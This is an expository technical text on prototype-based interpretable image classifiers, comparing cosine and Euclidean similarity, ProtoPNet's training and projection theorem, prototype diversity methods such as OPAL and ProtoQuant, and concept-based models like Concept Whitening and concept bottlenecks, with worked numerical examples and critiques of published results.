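*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2022) modified ProtoPNet by adopting cosine similarity, as TesNet had done, and by building each prototype from several parts that can move relative to one another to follow a bird's pose. A 3 by 3 prototype has nine part vectors. At each position in the grid, a small layer of the network predicts how far each part should shift, and the model compares each part with the latent vector at its shifted position.

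Each part vector and each patch vector has length 1/3 in this case, so concatenating nine of them gives a vector of length 1. The sum of the nine dot products is then the cosine between the concatenated vectors. A shifted position usually falls between grid cells, where the model blends neighbouring patch vectors, and blending shortens them. For example, the midpoint of two unit vectors at right angles has length 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues devised a blending method that preserves length.

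With a ResNet-50 backbone, the published accuracy on uncropped CUB-200-2011 photographs rose from 81.1% for ProtoPNet to 86.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet. The gain could have come from the moving parts, which were the most obvious new feature, but also from cosine similarity or from better hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training).

### The ProtoPNeXt experiment

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, built a common code framework called ProtoPNeXt to separate these causes. They compared three variants of ProtoPNet:

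- ordinary (rigid) prototypes with Euclidean distance
- rigid prototypes with cosine similarity
- deformable prototypes with cosine similarity

They trained each variant on CUB-200-2011 with six backbones: DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19. ResNet-50 was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living species, and the other five were pretrained on ImageNet.

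Willard and colleagues allowed every variant 12 days of graphics processor time on each backbone to find good settings, which took three days with four processors running in parallel. They chose the settings to try with Bayesian tuning, which fits a quick-to-compute statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick a promising next attempt. The settings included the number of prototypes per class (from 1 to 16), the learning rate, the size of the latent vectors and the weights of the terms in the training loss. They held back a tenth of the training photographs to compare the attempts.

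The cosine models did better than the Euclidean models on all six backbones, both in their best result and across the whole range of attempts. Even the first settings tried with cosine similarity beat the best Euclidean model from the full search. Rigid cosine models stopped improving after less than 100 of the 288 budgeted processor-hours, and on two backbones after less than 50.

Deformable parts added little accuracy. Among the models with the best validation accuracy, the rigid version was more accurate on five backbones, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, and the deformable version on one, by 0.2. Deformable models lost slightly less accuracy between the validation and test photographs, 0.9 points on average compared with 1.3. They also have more settings to tune and took longer to reach their best, so more computing time might have favoured them. On ResNet-50, ProtoPNet with rigid parts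 and cosine similarity reached 86.4%, matching the published figure for Deformable ProtoPNet. Willard and colleagues infer that researchers may have credited recent gains to the wrong cause.

A further search tried to maximize accuracy multiplied by the average of three prototype scores. The scores are higher when a model has few prototypes, when each prototype responds to the same body part in every picture, and when its response survives added noise. For the rigid ResNet-50 model, the average score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%. The resulting model had 253 prototypes for 200 species. Willard and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure only some of what makes a prototype interpretable.

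### Results since then

*Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five designs, including ProtoTree and ST-ProtoPNet, which keeps two sets of prototypes. The table shows accuracy figures from the paper's appendix for CUB-200-2011, first with Euclidean distance and then with cosine similarity.

| Model | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
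|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2 → 78.6 | 84.5 → 86.5 | 69.2 → 73.4 |
| TesNet | 74.0 → 77.4 | 86.3 → 86.2 | 66.0 → 72.5 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.5 → 78.1 | 82.8 → 86.5 | 64.8 → 74.2 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 → 64.2 | 73.6 → 82.5 | 12.4 → 57.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 50.0 → 76.9 | 76.3 → 86.1 | 46.5 → 73.4 |

Cosine similarity beats Euclidean distance in 14 of the 15 pairs, and the two nearly tie in the other. The size of the gain is less certain. Deformable ProtoPNet does badly with Euclidean distance, but Donnelly and colleagues designed it for cosine similarity. For ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, accuracy rose from the published 81.1% to 84.5% with Euclidean distance still in place, and switching to cosine similarity added another 2.0 points. On that backbone, tuning and other training changes seem to have mattered more than the choice of measure.

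The training schedule may also have hurt the Euclidean models. Each pass through the data was effectively a tenth as long as in the original ProtoPNet, and according to the appendix, the long original schedule probably helped Euclidean distance reach reasonable accuracy. The search could lengthen the schedule, but this left time for fewer attempts within the fixed budget. Cosine similarity may therefore have done better partly because it trains faster.

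In an appendix test, Moffett and colleagues kept ProtoPNet's logarithmic score but scaled the vectors to length 1 before measuring distance. On DenseNet-161, this raised accuracy on the birds from 69.2% to 77.8%, close to the cosine model's 78.6%. On Stanford Dogs, the scaled version came within about one percentage point of the cosine model on all three backbones. Ignoring length therefore accounts for most of the cosine model's advantage, except with VGG-19 on the birds, where scaling left accuracy at 67.3%, compared with 73.4% for the cosine model. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank unit vectors identically, so the remaining gap presumably comes from the shape of the logarithmic score and its effect on training.

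The appendix gives dimensional collapse as a partial explanation. In a collapsed latent space, the entries of the vectors vary together, so a vector holds much less information than its number of entries suggests. Moffett and colleagues classified the birds using only the few directions in which the latent vectors vary most, then added others one at a time. The Euclidean models stopped improving sooner than the cosine models. Scaling the vectors to length 1 reduced the collapse on DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 but not on VGG-19, which matches the pattern in the accuracies.

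A separate group, Li, Rudolf and colleagues, also tested densities. They trained each kind of prototype on CUB-200-2011 with both ProtoPNet's full multi-stage procedure and a simplified single-stage procedure with a fixed learning rate. In the table, ViT stands for vision transformer, a backbone in which the representation of each image patch can include information from every other patch.

| Measure | Full, ResNet50 | Full, DenseNet121 | Simplified, ResNet50 | Simplified, ViT |
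|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 73.9 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 23.4 |
| Gaussian | 6.4 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 4.2 |
| Cosine | 78.5 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| HyperPG | 77.8 | 78.7 | 74.3 | 72.9 |

Cosine similarity again beats Euclidean distance throughout. With the simplified procedure, the cosine and HyperPG models levelled off within 20 passes through the data, while the Euclidean models needed more than 200. Li, Rudolf and colleagues suspect that a transformer's latent vectors already lie close to a sphere, which would explain why Euclidean and Gaussian prototypes fail on ViT.

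The Euclidean figures need some caution because they differ greatly between versions of the study. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations*, an earlier version, reported 36.2% for Euclidean prototypes on Stanford Cars and 15.0% on Oxford Flowers. The later version reports 75.4% and 70.7%, while the figures for the other three measures on those datasets are unchanged. Cosine similarity still leads, with 79.6% and 85.5%, but by much less on both datasets.

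Methods that learn a spread have performed less well than those that use cosine similarity. HyperPG is more accurate than plain cosine similarity on birds with simple training, but less accurate with the full training procedure. Gaussian prototypes are competitive with some backbones and useless with others. Soria and colleagues' Gaussian version of ProtoPNet scored below the Euclidean original on all three of their datasets, with 81.4% against 83.9% on CUB-200-2011 (birds), 87.5% against 89.3% on Oxford Pets and 72.8% against 82.8% on Oxford Flowers. The TesNet they trained beat ProtoPNet on birds and pets but scored slightly lower on flowers, at 81.9%.

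## Arranging the latent space around the vectors

A small distance to a concept vector is informative only if training has placed similar parts close together, and ordinary training does not ensure that. Suppose a patch vector is (0, 0) and two concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is closer. If we multiply the first entry of every latent vector by 10 and divide a linear head's weights for that entry by 10, every logit stays the same. But the concept vectors are now (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the second is closer. A training loss that depends only on the logits is the same for both versions of the space.

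Ordinary training partly organizes the latent space by drawing the vectors of each class together, an effect called neural collapse. However, this effect acts on the single vector that represents a whole image. A model that compares parts needs the vectors for each kind of part, such as wings or beaks, to lie close together, with its prototypes among them.

### Cluster and separation terms

ProtoPNet's training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first stage, gradient descent (a long series of small changes that lower the training loss) adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The head's weights stay at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Chen and colleagues minimise

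loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the n training pictures. The cluster term, Clst, and the separation term, Sep, are

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², where p belongs to the class of picture i

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², where p belongs to any other class

Both terms take the minimum over all patch vectors z of picture i and all eligible prototypes p. Lowering Clst brings at least one patch of each picture close to a prototype of the picture's class. Lowering Sep increases the distance between the picture and the nearest prototype of another class.

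For example, suppose the smallest squared distance from any patch of a class A picture is 0.2 to prototype A1, 0.6 to A2, 0.4 to B1 and 0.9 to B2. The picture adds 0.2 to the sum in Clst and 0.4 to the sum in Sep. For this picture, the two terms pull A1 and its nearest patch together and push B1 and its nearest patch apart, but they don't affect A2 or B2.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the clustering and separation terms. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), a study of prototypes, uses 0.8 and 0.08 for audio and 0.004 and 0.0004 for heart traces, so the clustering weight is ten times the separation weight in both cases.

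Chen and colleagues expect the weights of −0.5 to help with separation, because a patch that lies too close to another class's prototype lowers the correct logit. Even with weights of 0, such a patch would increase the cross-entropy by raising the other class's logit. Uniform weights of −0.5 strengthen this effect only by multiplying every gap between logits by 1.5.

The example also shows a weakness in the cluster term. If A1 is the closest prototype for every picture of class A, Clst never pulls on A2, which may end up far from any patch. Li and colleagues' digit classifier had a separate term that drew every prototype towards some training picture. ProtoPNet has no such term and relies on projection instead.

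### Projection and the last layer

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with a vector from a training picture of its own class. According to *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), a paper on detecting signs of epilepsy in brain recordings, the original ProtoPNet does this only at epochs 10, 20 and 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the prototypes move freely in between. Projection also keeps prototypes out of regions of latent space that have no connection to the training data, according to the paper.

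The third stage changes only the head's weights and brings the cross-class ones close to zero. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w(c,j)|, over all prototypes j that do not belong to class c

This problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) reports the resulting weights for a variant of ProtoPNet that counts only each class's best-matching prototype. All cross-class weights were below 0.005 in absolute value, and every class's weight for its own score was above 1.

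*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that ProtoPNet's published code has no validation set and that accuracy on the test pictures helps determine when training stops. Several later models inherited this flaw. Accuracy figures from such code are likely to be somewhat too high, because the test pictures helped to choose the model.

### The projection theorem

Projection moves the prototypes after the backbone has adapted to their old positions. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) points out that this can increase the cross-entropy and lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on these effects.

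The theorem concerns a picture that the model classifies correctly before projection. It assumes that every class has m′ prototypes, with weights of 1 for their own class and 0 for other classes. It also assumes that projection does not change which patch of the picture is nearest to each prototype, and that no prototype moves far relative to its distance from that patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far is too far. Under these conditions, projection lowers the correct class's logit by at most

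Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raises any other logit by at most Δ. If the top two logits are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class, the required gap 2Δ is always more than 20 log 2, or about 13.9. The table shows what different values of δ allow. For prototypes of wrong classes, the limit is a fraction of their distance to the picture's nearest patch, minus a small constant.

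| δ | Largest move, correct class | Largest move, other classes | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5% of distance | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 4.9% of distance | 14.7 |
| 0.44 | 0.150 | 19.9% of distance | 16.2 |
| 0.64 | 0.168 | 14.2% of distance | 16.0 |

The bound is loose because the required gap never falls below 13.9, even as δ approaches 0 and the prototypes and logits barely change. A gap of 13.9 makes the correct class about a million times as probable as the runner-up. With m′ prototypes per class, the required ratio is at least 4 to the power m′, so each extra prototype per class multiplies this minimum by 4.

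The theorem assumes cross-class weights of 0, but they are still −0.5 at the first projection, so the gap between the model's actual logits has to be 1.5 times as large, or about 20.8.

### How often the guarantee applies

Some pictures may well reach the required gap. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a sparrow's head scores 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow. Ten differences of that size would total 25.1, which is enough. Ten differences like the one in the earlier sparrow example, where the scores were 1.993 and 0.697, would total 13.0, which is slightly too small.

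The limits on movement are harder to meet. No value of δ allows a prototype of the correct class to move more than about 0.17. Peng and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet without projection for ten epochs, which is when the original schedule first projects. They fitted its last layer, then measured the distance from each prototype to the most similar patch vector in the training set. The result was 1.36 for birds and 1.16 for cars, about eight and seven times the maximum.

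Distances this large also rule out the required gap. A patch at a distance of 1.36 from a prototype has a similarity score of only 0.43. If all ten prototypes of a class were that far from their nearest training patches and had weights of 1, the class's logit could not exceed 4.3 on any training picture. Individual prototypes may lie much closer than the reported figure, but the theorem probably covers few predictions at the first projection. It may cover more at later ones, since each prototype then starts from a real patch and has only ten epochs to move away from it.

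A prediction can stay the same even when the guarantee doesn't apply, and measured losses in accuracy from projection are mostly small. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) tested ProtoPool, a model whose classes share a pool of prototypes, before and after projection and found negligible differences on birds and cars. Song and colleagues found that their heart-trace models did about equally well with and without projection when trained on 4,000 or more samples.

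Peng and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy for ProtoPNet on cars, from 89.9% without projection to 86.1% with it. On birds, accuracy was 79.8% without projection and 79.2% with it. However, 79.2% is the same figure Chen and colleagues published for a smaller backbone, ResNet-34. Peng and colleagues say they used ResNet-50, so the bird comparison may mix two backbones.

Peng and colleagues recommend leaving projection out because their unprojected prototypes still resemble training patches, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 for ProtoPNet on birds. But ProtoPNet scores by distance, and a prototype 1.36 away from its illustration gives that illustration a score of 0.43, compared with 9.21 for an identical patch. By ProtoPNet's measure, the illustration would be a poor match for the prototype it is supposed to show. This objection doesn't apply to Peng and colleagues' own model, ProtoSolo,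 whose prototypes ended up within 0.01 of a training example. ProtoSolo compares each prototype with the values of one vector entry across all 49 positions, instead of with the patch vector at one position.

### Several prototypes for the same part

Projection gives every prototype a real patch, but several prototypes of a class can end up on almost the same one. Nothing in ProtoPNet's loss requires them to differ, and because scores are added up, copies can even produce a higher logit than distinct prototypes. Suppose a species' wing scores 4 against a wing prototype and its beak scores 2 against a beak prototype, while rival species score close to zero on both. Ten wing prototypes give the species a logit of 40, while five of each kind give it only 30. With the ten wing prototypes, the explanation would list ten pieces of evidence from the same part of the wing.

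*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a class's ten prototypes mark nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of ten prototypes mark the background and at least two mark the same part of the wing. On a dataset of manipulated video faces, eight of ten prototypes mark the background and the other two mark cheeks.

Lin and Wright measure the problem using part annotations for the birds in CUB-200-2011. They assign a prototype to a part if the prototype's marked region covers more than 20% of that part. Their first measure, Coverage, combines precision (the share of prototypes that fall on at least one part) and recall (the share of parts that at least one prototype captures).

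Coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If six of ten prototypes fall on the wing, the other four fall on the background, and the bird has five annotated parts, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.2, so Coverage is 0.3.

Their other measure is

Diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2

Redundancy is the average overlap between the marked regions of prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. In the example, all six prototypes are assigned to one of the five parts, so imbalance is 0.8.

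Lin and Wright designed the architecture of their own model, DAPL, to prevent copies. It adds ten attention heads after the backbone, and each head recomputes every patch vector by mixing information from all positions. The model compares the first prototype of each class only with the first head's output, the second prototype only with the second head's output, and so on. The table gives results on CUB-200-2011 with the DenseNet-161 backbone. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes across classes, and PixPNet is the model from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*.

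| Model | Coverage | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | 0.250 | 0.450 | 76.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 | 76.1% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 | 74.4% |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 | 81.6% |
| DAPL with foreground training | 0.596 | 0.427 | 81.7% |

Separate attention heads account for only part of the improvement. Lin and Wright note that prototypes on different heads can still converge on the same feature, so they add a loss term that penalises similarity between a head and the prototypes of other heads. Coverage was 0.523 when they made this term very weak and 0.600 at the best setting. Foreground training produced the largest gain in Diversity, from 0.277 to 0.427. It penalises matches on the background and needs a mask of the bird for every training picture.

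The measures can also mislead. PixPNet has the highest Diversity despite having the lowest Coverage, because prototypes that miss every part don't lower Diversity. A large marked region is more likely than a small one to cover 20% of a part, so vague prototypes may raise Coverage. Both measures depend only on location, so two prototypes on the same wing count as redundant even if one responds to its colour and the other to its stripes.

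### Prototypes at right angles

Another way to prevent copies is to require the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal, or at right angles to each other, in latent space. Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced this idea with TesNet in 2021. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes TesNet as representing each class through its own subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors. For example, two perpendicular vectors are enough to describe a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. In TesNet, the basis vectors are the prototypes of the class. Peng and colleagues add that TesNet works on the Grassmann manifold, a mathematical space in which each point is a subspace, so that the model can measure how far apart two classes are.

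Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of 1.41, so they can't be duplicates. But a 512-dimensional space can contain at most 512 mutually orthogonal vectors, and 200 classes with ten prototypes each need 2,000. Prototypes can therefore be orthogonal within each class, but not across all 200 classes.

Orthogonal prototypes can also match the same patch. The patch vector (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each of the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1). If no other patch matches either prototype better, both will mark the same place in the picture.

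### Fixed prototypes that compete for positions

Carretero and colleagues' own model, OPAL, makes the latent space large enough for all prototypes to be orthogonal and fixes the prototypes before training. With 200 bird species and five prototypes per species, the space has 1,000 dimensions. Each prototype is a vector with a 1 in a different entry and zeros elsewhere.

The backbone produces a grid of patch vectors as usual, and a small learned layer turns each into 1,000 numbers, one per prototype. A softmax at each position makes these numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, so one prototype's value can rise at a position only if others fall there. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest value across all positions. These 1,000 values, scaled to unit length, form a vector z that describes the whole image.

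Each class c has an anchor a(c), which is also a vector of length 1. Its entries are 1/√5, or 0.447, for the class's own five prototypes and 0 for the rest. The logit is the negative distance to the anchor:

logit(c) = −‖z − a(c)‖

If all of z's weight is split equally among the five prototypes of class c, its distance to the anchor is 0. If all the weight is on one of them, the cosine similarity drops to 0.447 and the distance rises to 1.05. Pictures that match all five prototypes are therefore closer to the anchor than pictures that match only one.

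A model with fixed prototypes still has to learn concepts. Comparing a vector with an axis means reading one of the vector's entries, so what a prototype responds to depends entirely on the learned layer before it. That layer has one weight vector per prototype and takes the dot product of each with the backbone's patch vector. OPAL has no projection step, so no training patch is identical to any of these weight vectors. Its explanations show the position that scores highest for each prototype, along with patches from other images that scored highest for the same prototype.

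Carretero and colleagues removed components of OPAL one at a time, with ConvNeXt-Tiny as the backbone. They defined a collapse score to measure how often prototypes peak at the same position. The score is 0% if the five prototypes of the correct class peak at five different positions and 100% if all five peak at the same one. The table shows the effect of the softmax competition.

| Dataset | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition |
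|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 82.0% | 85.6% | 77.3% | 1.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 85.5% | 90.3% | 78.7% | 1.4% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 87.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 4.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 94.0% | 96.1% | 72.1% | 0.1% |

Without competition, the five prototypes of a bird species together occupy only about 1.9 distinct positions on average, even though they are orthogonal. Accuracy is a poor indicator of this collapse, since the collapsed models are slightly more accurate on pets and dogs. A low collapse score doesn't guarantee that the prototypes cover different parts of the bird either, because it counts two neighbouring positions as different even if both lie on the same wing.

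Carretero and colleagues tested some settings both with and without the fixed anchors. In those settings, the anchors raised accuracy by an average of 4.07 percentage points, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.4 points on dogs to a gain of 19.9 on cars. The researchers did not report results for the complete model with only the anchors removed, so it is unclear how much the anchors contribute to the final design.

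They also replaced the competition and the maximum with averaging over positions. Accuracy on the birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype matches the same annotated body part, fell from 50.5 to 40.3. Stability, which measures whether the prototype still matches that part when noise is added to the picture, fell from 75.9 to 65.1.

### The limit on OPAL's confidence

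OPAL's formula has a side effect on its probabilities. Any two anchors are orthogonal vectors of length 1, so they are √2 apart. By the triangle inequality, a picture's distances to two anchors can differ by at most √2, and so can the two logits. The best case is a picture that lies exactly on the anchor of its class, with a logit of 0 for that class and −1.41 for every other. With 200 classes, its probability is

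1 / (1 + 199 × e^(−√2)) = 1 / (1 + 199 × 0.243) ≈ 2.0%

Even a perfect match therefore gets a probability of only 2%, about four times the 0.5% of a random guess. The maximum is 10.3% for the 37 breeds of Oxford Pets and 0.4% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model still picks the class with the nearest anchor, but the probabilities don't measure the model's confidence.

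Classifiers with bounded logits usually multiply them by a scale factor before the softmax. A factor of 7 would raise OPAL's limit for 200 classes from 2% to 99%. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives such a factor, so the 2% limit applies to the published formula, though the released code may differ.

The low limit might even help to arrange the space. In ordinary training, a picture has less effect on the logit of its correct class as the probability of that class approaches 100%. Under OPAL's formula that probability never exceeds 2%, so training keeps pulling correctly classified pictures towards their anchors at almost full strength.

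### A codebook for a frozen backbone

The methods described so far change the backbone so that its patch vectors suit the prototypes. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves a trained backbone unchanged and looks for vectors that suit its existing latent space. It calls this set a codebook and suggests using about ten times as many vectors as classes, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species.

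The first of two training stages doesn't use class labels. It assigns each patch vector to the codebook vector with the highest cosine similarity, then moves only the codebook vector to reduce the squared distance between them. Each codebook vector therefore moves towards the middle of the patch vectors assigned to it. The second stage trains a new head. At each position, a softmax over the cosine similarities makes the codebook vectors compete, much as in OPAL. The model keeps each codebook vector's highest value across the image and combines these values in a weighted sum with no negative weights.

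The printed formula for this softmax multiplies each cosine by a constant of 0.1. Because cosines differ by at most 2, no codebook vector could get more than 1.22 times the share of another, so there would be hardly any competition. Janusz and colleagues write that smaller constants sharpen the competition, which is true only if the model divides by the constant. With division, a codebook vector with a cosine of 0.9 would get about 80% of the total if the other 1,999 had cosines of 0.

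Janusz and colleagues describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, but these are tied to the data less closely than projected prototypes are. A codebook vector lies near many training patches but may not be identical to any of them, so a person can see only the patches nearest to it.

Janusz and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well ordinary training has already arranged the space. They tested this on birds by replacing every patch vector with its nearest codebook vector and passing the result to the original head. Accuracy was 84.6% with 500 codebook vectors and 87.4% with 4,000, compared with 88.4% for the unmodified network, so the patch vectors must already form fairly tight groups. But the backbone had already been trained to classify these same species, so the groups may reflect species as much as body parts.

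Song and colleagues avoid that problem by arranging the space before they use any class labels. Their model learns to give similar prototype scores to two heart traces from the same patient and different scores to traces from different patients, while an extra loss term keeps the prototypes apart. They then use labels to assign the prototypes to diagnoses, and projection ties each prototype to a real trace. Seven final-year medical students judged 91.4% of these prototypes to be good examples of their diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of prototypes learned from labels. The label-trained model was slightly more accurate, however. The study was small and did not involve photographs, but it suggests that the vectors that best separate classes aren't always the ones people find most typical.

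## Vectors for concepts that people have named

A projected prototype has a picture but no name, so a person who sees a patch of wing has to guess whether the vector stands for its colour, stripes or shape. Cluster centres have no names either. PCMNet, from *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), clusters the latent vectors of car and bird parts and scores a new picture by cosine similarity to the cluster centres. One of its explanations includes the words "lofty fenders", which must come from somewhere else because clustering produces only centres.

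Other methods start with a named concept. A person supplies either pictures that show the concept or a word that a text network turns into a vector. The vector is meant to represent that concept, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

Like other concept vectors, the vector for a named concept can be a point or a direction, and this affects which pictures count as good examples. Suppose the vector for "striped" is (1, 0) and two pictures have the latent vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0). If the concept is a point, the first picture matches it perfectly and the second is at a distance of 2. If the concept is a direction, the second picture is three times as striped as the first.

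### Concept Whitening

Concept activation vectors depend on the latent space of a trained network, which may not separate the concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the latent space instead. They point to two faults in ordinary latent spaces. If the latent vectors form a cluster far from the origin, every concept direction points towards that cluster. If the cluster is elongated, the directions of unrelated concepts can both lean towards its long axis.

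Their module takes the place of one batch normalisation layer, a standard layer that centres and rescales each entry of the latent vectors but leaves the entries correlated. It works in three steps:

1. **Centre.** Subtract the average latent vector μ from every latent vector.
2. **Decorrelate.** Multiply by a whitening matrix W, which gives every entry a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between entries.
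3. **Rotate.** Turn the whole space with a matrix Q so that the example pictures of the first concept lie as far as possible along the first axis, those of the second concept along the second axis, and so on.

The complete calculation is

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Rotation preserves lengths and angles, and whitened entries stay uncorrelated however the space turns, so the last step doesn't undo the one before.

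In a two-dimensional example, the average latent vector of all pictures is (10, 10). The latent vectors spread three times as widely along the diagonal on which both entries rise together as they do across it. The table shows the average vectors of two concepts.

| Stage | Airplane | Bed | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original space | (12, 11) | (11, 12) | 0.996 |
| After centring | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
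| After decorrelating | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Here the concepts already lie on the axes. If they had been at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), rotating them 37° clockwise would have moved them onto the axes.

The program trains the network to classify pictures while keeping Q fixed. After every 20 batches, it runs the concept examples through the network and adjusts only Q. Because the module replaces an existing layer, Chen, Bei and Rudin could start from trained networks and needed just one more pass through the data.

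They tested it on Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The concepts came from MS COCO, a collection with 80 labelled kinds of object. Each run used three concepts picked at random, and the table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Backbone | Original network | With Concept Whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
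| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The extra pass through the data may have helped the modified networks slightly. The small drop in accuracy is also less surprising because the module constrains the network so little. Only three axes are tied to named concepts, the others can represent anything, and the later layers use all of them. Concept Whitening therefore fails the sole-route condition, and Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge that it gives some insight into a network without fully explaining its computations.

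### How pure the named axes are

To test purity, Chen, Bei and Rudin ranked held-out pictures of all 80 objects by their position along one concept's axis. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random picture of the concept ranks above a random picture of something else. An axis that ranks pictures at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. They tested 14 concepts, seven at a time. The axes were generally purer than concept activation vectors, the vectors from a similar post-hoc method, and the best single unit of an ordinary network.

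In an ordinary ResNet18, the vectors for pictures of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74. With Concept Whitening, the average was 0.05. A third network was trained without whitening but with an extra loss for recognising the concepts along chosen axes, and its average was still about 0.74. A network can therefore learn to tell concepts apart even when their vectors point in much the same direction.

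An axis doesn't always measure the concept it is named after. When the module replaced the second layer of the network, the pictures furthest along the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those furthest along the "bed" axis had warm colours. When it replaced the 16th layer, the top pictures matched the names. Each axis takes its name from its example pictures, but the network can separate those pictures from others only by the features it has computed up to that layer.

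Decorrelation can also be too strict. Airplanes and sky usually appear together, so forcing their axes to be uncorrelated misrepresents how they occur. Chen, Bei and Rudin suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes and removing correlations only between groups.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the first stage gives a picture a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept, such as "curved beak". The head then computes the class from these scores alone, whereas Concept Whitening also lets other information affect the class. A person who disagrees with a score can overwrite it, which researchers call an intervention, and see whether the prediction changes.

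Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe three ways to train the concept predictor and the head. Independent training trains the head on the true concept labels, although it will later receive predicted scores. Sequential training trains the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then trains the head on its scores. Joint training trains both together and often gives the best accuracy, but the scores can stop matching the concepts they are named after.

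The usual head is linear. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a distance. Each class has one prototype, a list of zeros and ones that states which concepts a typical member should show. The model compares a picture's concept scores c with the prototype p by Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the differences in the separate entries:

d = |c₁ − p₁| + |c₂ − p₂| + … + |c_K − p_K|

The classifier picks the class whose prototype is closest to the image's vector. Each prototype is a point in a space whose axes all have names, so a person can read it as a rule without looking at any picture.

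Suppose a picture scores 0.9 for "red wing", 0.2 for "curved beak" and 0.6 for "white belly", and there are two species.

| Concept | Score | Prototype A | Mismatch with A | Prototype B | Mismatch with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Curved beak | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| White belly | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Distance | | | 0.7 | | 1.5 |

The model predicts A. The red wing adds the same amount to both distances, so it does not affect the choice. Most of the remaining doubt about A comes from the belly. If a person looks at the photograph and sets "white belly" to 0, the distances become 1.3 and 0.9, and the prediction changes to B.

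Zhang and colleagues learn the prototypes by starting with entries that can take any value between 0 and 1. The training loss pulls the prototype of the correct class towards the picture's scores and pushes the others away. Two penalties encourage short lists of concepts and push entries towards 0 or 1, and a final step rounds each entry.

### Manhattan distance against a linear head

Zhang and colleagues' classifier is a restricted linear head, although they motivate it partly by the limited expressive power of logistic regression, the standard linear head. A concept with score c adds c to the distance if the class's prototype has a 0 for that concept, and 1 − c if it has a 1. Subtracting the sum of all scores, which is the same for every class, leaves only the concepts on the class's list, each of which lowers the distance by 2c − 1. Ranking classes by smallest distance is therefore the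 same as ranking them by largest sum of 2c − 1 over their lists. In the example, the sums are 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for A and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for B, and they differ by 0.8, as the distances do.

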